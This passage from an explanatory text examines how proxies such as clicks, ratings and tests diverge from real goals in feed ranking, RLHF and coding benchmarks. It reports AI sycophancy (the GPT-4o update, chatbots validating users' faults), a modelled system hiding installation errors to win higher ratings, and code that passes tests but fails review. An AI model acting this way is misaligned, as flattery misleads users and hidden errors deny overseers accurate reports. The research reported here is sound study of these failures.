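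*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) independently tested five alternative feed rankings, four designed to reduce political polarisation and one to increase people's knowledge of the news. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Unlike the Twitter audit, it randomly assigned people to a ranking or to a control group with ordinary feeds. One ranking promoted compassionate or reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

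Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the amount it has grown in the United States, on average, every two and a half years. An earlier experiment by Piccardi and others, which demoted hostile political posts on X for ten days, found a reduction of 2.1 points.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that its ordinary ranking was not even maximising time on the site, at least for people using it on a computer. Platforms may therefore be able to change their rankings without losing business.

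The changes made users' reports of their recent experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. Two rankings reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount: the news ranking and the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage. The news ranking also made reported experiences worse by 0.068 standard deviations, while the other caused no statistically significant decline. A platform that measured only user satisfaction might reject the news ranking, while one that measured only polarisation might adopt it without noticing that users' experiences had become worse.

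All these effects are small, and the experiment could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Many of the 17,095 people who installed the extension dropped out early or never completed the later surveys, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that these rates differed between the groups.

Other researchers ask people about their values in general instead of their reactions to particular posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses a 57-question survey of what matters to the user to set the weights of a feed, without needing ratings of individual tweets. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people with particular values. The study concludes that ranking by stated preference is a promising complement to engagement ranking, but not a replacement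 for it.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

Chatbot developers can also train on their users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal influences the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

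An example with invented scores shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 5.4. If the scores stay the same but user ratings count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5.

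Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

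Despite the testers' vague doubts, the company launched the model because the numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on this mistake because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to training. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that uses those ratings.

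OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from flattery, let more users test models before launch and offer a choice of personalities. In its second account, published on 2 May, it promised to test for flattery, let interested users try models early and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

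That last promise most directly addresses the decision that went wrong. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure than an immediate rating, but a person who enjoys flattery may keep enjoying it for months. Neither account reports the effect of removing only the thumbs-up signal, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is therefore good evidence that favourable user ratings can accompany a bad update, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it.

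### Do people prefer assistants that flatter them?

Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured it in 11 language models and then tested its effects on people. In the 2026 version, published in *Science* under the same title, they report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

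One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The choice of posts probably exaggerates the problem a little, because any disagreement with Reddit counts as sycophancy, even when there are good reasons for it.

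The tests ran from March to August 2025. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is now more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the commercial models in the study with later ones. Sycophancy was widespread among the models tested, but the results do not measure today's assistants.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and the other half to a version instructed to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The table compares the two groups.

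| Measure after the conversation | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | 10% lower |
| Rating of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

A company that compared these two chatbots by their ratings would choose the one that left people less willing to make amends. Participants were also about equally likely to call either chatbot objective or fair, so those who were flattered often took the flattery for an impartial opinion.

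However, the comparison chatbot had instructions to disapprove, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. People may simply dislike a chatbot that tells them they behaved badly. The study also recorded people's stated intentions immediately after the conversation, which may differ from what they later did. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a single reply. The comparison reply followed the community's verdict this time, and the sycophantic reply again received higher ratings and made people less willing to repair the conflict. Three experiments reported in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in total, showed the same general pattern.

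Users may also give an assistant low ratings for correctly disagreeing with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices chatbots with high or low sycophancy to help them with machine-learning problems. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept the theory and gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. Training on that rating would teach the model to agree with the mistake. Participants largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected the answers, and one who did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. But participants gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher scores for offering alternative ideas and for how much it improved their work.

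What people notice may depend on what researchers ask them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots on specific signs of sycophancy, such as uncritical agreement. They rated the highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher on these signs than the others. Direct questions can therefore collect information that a thumbs-up leaves out, at least when the chatbots differ this much.

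The effects of sycophancy on judgement are less predictable than the first studies might suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked 249 experts how conversations with a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. Of these experts, 82.3 per cent expected the choices to become more polarised, but in the experiment they became less polarised. Flattery can evidently make someone more certain about a quarrel without making people more extreme in general, so a developer who wants to know its effect on a particular kind of decision will have to measure it.

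### The case for watching what people do

Surveys also have problems, and there are good reasons to trust behaviour more. People can easily tell a researcher that they want more foreign news, and saying so makes them look serious. Watching it takes time, so it is better evidence that they want it. A platform that relied on survey answers might fill users' feeds with serious material that they don't open.

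Behavioural data also covers everyone who uses a service, whereas few people answer surveys. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video, and 600 of them think it was worth their time. If 5 per cent of the satisfied viewers and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones answer a survey, the platform receives 30 favourable answers and 40 unfavourable ones. Satisfaction then appears to be 43 per cent instead of 60. This is the problem of selective labels again, except that here the users decide which outcomes are recorded. Meta gives some answers more weight to correct for this, but weighting works only if the company knows how people who answer differ from those who do not.

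It also isn't obvious that a person's considered preference should always take priority. The party guest may really have loved the crisps. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that some people valued its validation as emotional support. About 9.46 per cent of the discussions expressed serious concern. People who post about a chatbot may differ from those who only use it, but treating every thumbs-up for a kind answer as an error would be a mistake.

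These are strong arguments against replacing behavioural data with surveys, but they are weaker as a defence of engagement optimisation. The guest who empties the bowl is not faking anything, and someone who gives up an hour to scroll may regret exactly that. The difficulty of faking behaviour shows that people really did what the data record, but not that they would choose to do it again after thinking about it.

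Combining behavioural data with users' stated preferences is more promising than relying on either alone, since they tend to go wrong in different ways. Milli and colleagues describe a method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with users' stated preferences and helps to predict them. Meta's survey model works on a similar principle. A platform can then use plentiful behavioural data and rely on a smaller number of direct answers to interpret it.

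Even a perfect combination of these measures would cover only the people who use the service. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study told chatbots about their quarrels, but the other person in each quarrel was not part of the conversation. If a flattered user decides not to apologise, that person is harmed too, and neither the user's ratings nor a survey of users will record the harm.

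## Does asking human raters to compare answers fill the gap?

Comparisons by human raters avoid some of the problems with clicks and thumbs-up ratings. Raters usually follow written instructions, so their choices depend less on impulse. But a reward model is typically trained only on the request, the two answers and the rater's choice, not on why the rater made that choice or what the rater knew.

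Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", which covers anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context when developers pool anonymous comparisons from many people. So are facts available only to the rater, such as the date. The rater's instructions can also be hidden context. The AI company Anthropic asked for the more helpful answer in one set of comparisons and the less harmful one in another, and a model trained on both sets has no input that shows which question a rater was answering.

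### How the reward model settles disagreements

The Bradley–Terry formula described earlier assumes that all the comparisons reflect one set of scores, plus random error. When raters want different things, there may be no such set to find, but training produces one anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. For any answer a,

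BC(a) = average, over the alternatives b, of P(a preferred to b)

Answer a scores higher than answer b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). Roughly, this is because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score.

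Their example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. The table adds invented values to this example.

| Content | Worth to 80% of users | Worth to 20% of users | Expected utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
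| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The aid information has the higher expected utility, which is the average worth across all users. But raters prefer the other content in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 points higher. Training then pushes the chatbot towards that content for everyone, including the students who need the grant. The split would be the same if the aid information were worth 1,000 to those students, and collecting more comparisons would only confirm it.

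Borda count is not the same as majority rule, because it depends on how an answer does against every alternative. Suppose raters compare three answers:

| Answer | Worth to 60% of raters | Worth to 40% of raters | Expected utility | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and A has by far the highest expected utility. But B wins 40 per cent of comparisons with A and all comparisons with C, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, which is nobody's favourite, A would come first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring compromise answers, which no group strongly objects to, over polarising ones.

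Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60 per cent falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40 per cent and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors could influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. This is probably a bigger risk when feedback comes from users who care about the outcome than when it comes from contractors who do not.

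Preference learning ranks answers by expected utility if hidden context affects every answer in the same random way. Ordinary slips of judgement may meet this condition, but differences in income do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can reliably recover the expected-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

It is not always obvious that we should want that ranking. Expected utility can let a small group with very strong preferences decide the outcome, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight, which is bad for students who need a grant but could be good if the small group wants something that harms other people.

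### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for every answer, and predicts

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If two means are 1 point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 per cent of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64 per cent. An answer gets a wide distribution when it often loses to generally worse answers and beats generally better ones, which may indicate missing context.

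To measure the effect across a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

A low r² means the answers explain little of the variation in scores. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without telling the model which instruction each rater had followed. They also tried a "categorical" version, which learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

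| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The missing instruction lowered r² in both versions. But a developer could not tell from one value of r² whether a dataset was mixed, because 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other. The test was also fairly easy, since the two instructions often conflict and each applied to half the data. A small minority with unusual needs might barely change r².

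The method does not identify the missing context either. A wide distribution might come from differences in income, confusing instructions or careless raters, so Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the flagged answers to look for an explanation. The method also cannot measure how strongly people feel. The college comparisons look the same whether aid information is worth 10 or 1,000 to low-income students, so a more elaborate model of the same comparisons cannot recover the difference.

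### What does a split vote mean?

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that at least three very different situations could lead raters to divide equally between two answers. The table shows what would happen if the developer asked a second person, asked the same person again, or let people answer "neither".

| Cause of the 50–50 split | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers on two occasions | People answer "neither" if allowed |
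|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a momentary preference that varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the random variation in the first case, offer the two groups different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell these cases apart using anonymous forced choices, however many they collect. The developer needs both repeat questions, to identify stable disagreement, and a "neither" option, to identify missing preferences.

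They tested this only on synthetic data that matched their theory. They also assume that a rater's two answers are related only through the rater's stable preferences, but a real rater may remember the first answer and repeat it.

Asking people to rank more answers at once can also help. Suppose half of all raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Complete rankings would reveal the difference between these two populations, which is invisible in anonymous pairwise comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers.

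### Annotation as measurement

All of this assumes that most raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the answers. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. As they acknowledge, comparing two concrete answers is often easier than answering such a question, but judging political neutrality or emotional support may not be.

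Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing these raters should not shift the averages so far in one direction. This does not show that the remaining ratings are more accurate, because inconsistent raters may also hold different views, and excluding them would remove those views from the data.

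Consistency checks also miss raters who understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so the developer may mistake their different definitions for different preferences. Clearer instructions would address this better than a separate model for each rater.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow methods from survey research to separate these sources of variation. Their model distinguishes an item's difficulty, a rater's general tendencies, temporary conditions such as tiredness, and the rater's interpretation of a particular item. They applied it to a dataset in which four people judged 500 pairs of statements, deciding whether one statement followed from the other. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and the explanations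 for them, including their own.

Whether errors varied more between items or between people depended on how the researchers defined an error. When an error meant a label that departed from the consensus, errors varied more between items (standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 between people). When it meant a label that the same person later rejected, errors varied much more between people (1.19, compared with 0.05 between items). People therefore still stood by many of their labels that departed from the consensus.

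Chew and colleagues conclude that a single correct label describes this task poorly. But they studied only four people and one task, and they caution that raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as looking for repeated words. They recommend collecting repeat judgements and information about raters, which would make it easier to check for shared shortcuts.

### Differences that raters do not notice

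An even split can also result from a difference that is important but hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the real difference in value between two answers, Δ, by the attention the comparison gets, β:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = η + βΔ

Here η is any default tendency, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. With no default tendency, the better answer has a 52.5 per cent chance of winning when the real difference is 0.1 and attention is 1, and also when the real difference is 2 and attention is 0.05. A reward model would score the two answers in each pair as nearly equal, even though one answer in the second pair might be sound and the other might have a serious but well-hidden mistake.

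Developers cannot easily make up for raters' inattention by collecting more comparisons. When raters pay little attention to a difference between answers, halving that attention roughly quadruples the number of comparisons a developer needs to tell which answer is better. If raters do not notice the difference at all, no number of comparisons is enough.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to each of the others in 60 per cent of comparisons, but they prefer B to C in 88 per cent because C's faults are obvious next to B. A then wins an average of 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 64 per cent. The reward model ranks answers by their average win rate (the Borda rule), so it puts B first.

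Xing looked for evidence of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2 per cent of the variation in win rates did not fit any single set of scores, whereas chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent on average. The excess is small and, as Xing acknowledges, may come from combining different voters and questions, so it is only weak evidence of uneven attention.

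Response times might help to show how close a comparison was. In a visual experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time revealed slightly more about the size of the difference than a single choice did, which was almost nothing. It is unclear how well this would work for long written answers, where a quick decision may mean the rater did not read them.

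### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a careful rater may be unable to see what matters. For example, an AI system that installs software may do most of its work in the background and leave the rater with a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when raters must guess the rest in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, raters judge the work by what they believe happened, so standard training maximises how good the work looks to them.

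Suppose an installation succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A success is worth 10 points and a reported failure is worth 0. Raters give 9 points to a log that shows no errors, because they are fairly sure it means success, and 0 to a log that shows an error. If the system hides its errors instead of reporting them, the true value falls by an average of 1 point, because users cannot fix a failure they do not know about.

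| Behaviour | Average true value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Report errors | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Hide errors | 5.0 | 9.0 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning behaviour that looks better because it makes raters overestimate it more. Their definition does not require intent to deceive.

Suspicious raters create the opposite problem. Suppose a system does work worth 8 but reports it briefly, so raters doubt the work and score it 5. If the system spends time documenting every step, the work is worth only 7, but raters can see its value and score it 7. Training then favours wasting effort on documentation, which Lang and colleagues call "overjustification".

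They prove that if training in their model favours a behaviour that is not truly best over one that is, the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, that raters tend to choose what they believe is better, and that the same events always look the same to them.

A developer could try to correct for this by modelling what raters see and believe. This is reliable only if the developer knows roughly what raters conclude from each log and the ratings leave no ambiguity about what raters value. Suppose two kinds of installation produce the same log and raters consider them equally likely. Raters would give that log the same rating whether they valued the installations at 5 and 5 or at 0 and 10, so the developer cannot tell from the rating whether the difference between the installations matters to them. If no such ambiguity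 remains, small errors about raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the values the developer infers.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simple simulations where standard training failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one success to luck because some ambiguity remained. Real raters would be harder to model, since their beliefs differ and they do not think through every possible event. The reward model may also have to infer facts that it cannot observe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) shows that, in that case, more comparisons reduce sampling error but do not remove errors caused by a wrong model of the hidden facts.

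### Would knowing more about people help?

Some reward models already use information about the rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that estimate each person's reliability, let it vary with the type of question, or predict it from demographic information. Predicting reliability from demographics is risky because a model that treats a group's different needs as carelessness will give that group's choices less weight, which could make the original problem worse.

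Using the information to give people different answers is more promising. If the college chatbot knew which students had low incomes, it could show them aid information and show everyone else other content. Expected utility would rise to 2.8, compared with 2.0 for showing the aid information to everybody and 0.8 for showing it to nobody.

However, the company running the chatbot would then have to collect students' incomes or guess them from other information. If it stores the incomes, it could leak them or use them for another purpose. Guessing avoids an awkward question, but students may not realise the company has inferred their income, and incorrect guesses will give some of them the wrong content.

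The chatbot can provide some of the benefit without knowing anything about the student. Suppose it gives everyone the other content plus a short note about grants, and this combined answer is worth 0.9 to the majority and 9 to the minority. Expected utility would be 2.52, not far below 2.8. But raters would still vote 80 to 20 against adding the note, because the majority slightly prefers the answer without it. The developer would need a reason other than the comparisons to add it.

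*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that methods designed for diverse raters can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single choice, so collecting more varied feedback does not guarantee more varied answers.

Personalisation can also entrench people's existing preferences. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may skip information about it, and a system that learns from this will show the student less of it. In the Twitter study described earlier, a feed based on users' stated preferences became less partisan mostly by dropping tweets from their political opponents. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check that a person's preferences are stable before personalising. That would prevent a system from adapting to random answers, but a preference can be stable because the person has never come across the alternative.

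These objections are weaker when the relevant context is a practical fact, such as whether a student qualifies for a grant, than when it is a political opinion or a liking for praise. Using practical facts also often requires less data. The chatbot could ask students whether they want to check if they qualify, use the answer in that conversation and then delete it.

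## Can a test built on recorded data reveal the error?

Developers usually test a predictive model on records held out of training. Such a test cannot catch a wrong proxy, because the held-out records omit the same things as the training records.

Suppose a company wants to find customers whose support problems remain unsolved, but its log shows only who reopened a ticket. Of 100 customers in the held-out records, 20 reopened their tickets. Another 20 still had a problem but gave up. Model A flags exactly the 20 who reopened their tickets, while model B flags all 40.

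| Model | Accuracy according to the log | Accuracy on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 100% |

The company would choose model A, however many tickets it tested.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure or prediction captures its claimed target. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s because they often study things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a review of measurement with AI by the economists Dell and Rambachan, explains the approach. Researchers use theory to work out what a good measure should correlate with (convergent validity) and what it should be distinct from (discriminant validity), then check both.

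Convergent validity requires that people who score high on a depression questionnaire also tend to receive a diagnosis of depression when a clinician interviews them. But depression and anxiety often occur together, so a questionnaire that measured anxiety instead might pass that check. If its scores correlated at 0.5 with depression and 0.7 with anxiety, it would show some convergent validity but fail on discriminant validity. A clinic that relied on it could treat the wrong condition.

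Measures that software extracts from text have the same weakness. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses scores that rate a scientific paper as novel when a language model's numerical representation of it is far from those of earlier papers. The distance may reflect a new idea, or only a different topic or vocabulary.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Researchers have usually judged discriminant validity by comparing correlations, with no agreed threshold for failure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns the comparison into a statistical test.

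1. The analyst lists one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and an impermissible outcome that the model should not be predicting. For law school admissions, the permissible outcomes might be grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible one might be gender.
2. Using a separate set of cases, the analyst converts the model's score into a calibrated probability for each outcome. If the model gives many people the same score and 70 per cent of them get good grades, that score becomes a 70 per cent chance of good grades. It might also become a 50 per cent chance of being a woman.
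3. On fresh cases, the analyst calculates how wrong each probability was for each person. This is the loss.
4. The analyst checks whether the losses are larger for the impermissible outcome, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose an applicant with those two probabilities is a woman who gets good grades. The model's squared-error loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for grades and (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 for gender, so she counts in the model's favour.

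Formally, the model has the property that Coston is testing for if

E[loss on the impermissible outcome] > E[loss on permissible outcome j], for every j

A model that predicts gender worse than grades but better than bar passage does not meet the definition. When there are several permissible outcomes, the procedure ranks the losses for each person and averages the rank of the impermissible outcome, which is less strict than the definition. With three permissible outcomes, the average rank would be 2.5 if all four outcomes were interchangeable. A model that always predicted gender worse than two of the permissible outcomes and better than the third would give gender a rank of 3, which is above 2.5, so it would pass.

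Coston tried the procedure on data about American law students. The main model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and bar passage. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 per cent of students. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent.

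Coston also tested a model trained to hide race, and it did not pass the test for race either. Its scores correlated only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the permissible outcomes, so an analyst who looked only at correlations might have approved it.

This second result is hard to interpret because 93 per cent of the students were white. After calibration, a model with no information about race would give every student a 93 per cent chance of being white. Its average loss would be about 0.25 on the logarithmic scale that Coston used, while a model with no information about first-year grades would have a loss of about 0.69. So even uninformative models would appear to predict race better than grades. Calibration puts the predictions on a common scale, but a lopsided outcome is still easier to predict than an even one.

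There is better evidence of a problem with the main model. It scores a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white student 89 per cent of the time, but it scores a student with above-median first-year grades above one without them only 63 per cent of the time. These figures do not depend on how common each group is.

### What a pass or a failure means

Coston's second trial used COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The score did not pass the test for either impermissible outcome.

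COMPAS came very close to passing the test for race. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a result, was 0.0255. Because Coston ran two tests, the smaller p-value had to be at or below 0.025. If race had been the only test, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

Failing the test is inconclusive because the procedure limits the risk of wrongly passing a model but not the risk of wrongly failing one. A model may fail because the sample is too small. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the model still fails, reconsidering what it was built to predict. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

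A pass does not prove validity either. If COMPAS had passed for race, that would have shown only that it predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race. Re-arrest would still depend on where police patrol. Coston calls re-arrest a problematic proxy, uses it only to illustrate the method, and notes that the data also have selective labels.

The test can only rule out alternatives that somebody thought of and recorded. A health-care algorithm might easily pass with race as the impermissible outcome because it was built to predict costs. An analyst could expose the mistake of using cost to measure illness only by naming cost as the impermissible outcome and comparing it with some better record of illness.

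### Measuring the target for a few cases

An organisation that lacks a better record can sometimes create one for a small random sample. Dell and Rambachan describe how such a sample can correct conclusions from a much larger set of labels, even if those labels are badly biased. The simplest version is

corrected average = average label in all the data + average of (target − label) in the sample

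Suppose a company has 100,000 support tickets, and its software labels 80 per cent of them as solved. The company phones 400 customers at random and asks whether their problems were solved. In this sample, 50 tickets labelled solved were not, and 10 labelled unsolved were. The average difference between the customers' answers and the labels is (10 − 50) / 400, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 74.

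If the company had ignored the labels and used only the phone calls, it would have needed about 600 calls to be equally precise. The labels are therefore still useful, but the company no longer has to trust them, because poor labels would only widen the interval. More accurate labels would narrow it further.

The correction applies only to the average, so the company still does not know which of the other 99,600 tickets have the wrong label. The labels may also be less accurate for some groups of customers than others, even if the overall average is correct. If only 40 of the 400 customers spoke a minority language, the interval for that group would extend roughly 12 points either side of the estimate. To get a more precise estimate for a small group, the company has to sample more customers from it.

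It can do that without biasing the result if it knows each customer's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly. As with the bail records, the outcomes it did not measure must be "missing at random", given the recorded characteristics.

Unanswered calls can break this condition, just as unanswered user surveys can. Suppose every customer with an unsolved problem answers the phone but only half of the others do. The company then reaches 260 of the 400, and the same formula gives about 63 per cent instead of 70. The confidence interval, about 58 to 68, excludes the true figure.

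Without a random sample, the researcher has to assume something about how the labels go wrong, such as that software makes the same mistakes in one region as in another. Agreement among several AI systems is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because Dell and Rambachan note that the systems' training data overlap and their errors tend to be correlated. They also cite Baumann and colleagues, who repeated labelling tasks from 21 published studies and found that a few rewordings of the prompt could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant.

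Some targets cannot be measured even for a few cases. Phoning a random sample of people would not reliably reveal who had committed a crime. A court cannot observe whether jailed defendants would have returned for trial, though it can sometimes calculate a range for how many would have. In research on trust or well-being, even a careful assessment is a proxy. Dell and Rambachan use "ground truth" only to mean the careful application of a stated definition, so a company that defines "solved" badly will get a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

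### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also rely on what a computer can check. In a common kind of benchmark, or standard set of test problems, an agent receives a bug report from a real software project and must fix the code. Automated tests then check the result. The project's programmers wrote most of these tests for their own fix. The target is code the project can use, and the proxy is passing the tests.

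METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. It passed the tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found that none was ready to use.

Four of the 15 passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that repairs would take an average of 26 minutes. The original programmers needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work may still have been useful. But the estimate is rough, and two mature projects with high standards are not typical of all software.

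METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger comparison. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models wrote for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems. They also reviewed some of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know who had written each change.

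The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as a score of 100, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes only had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported fault.

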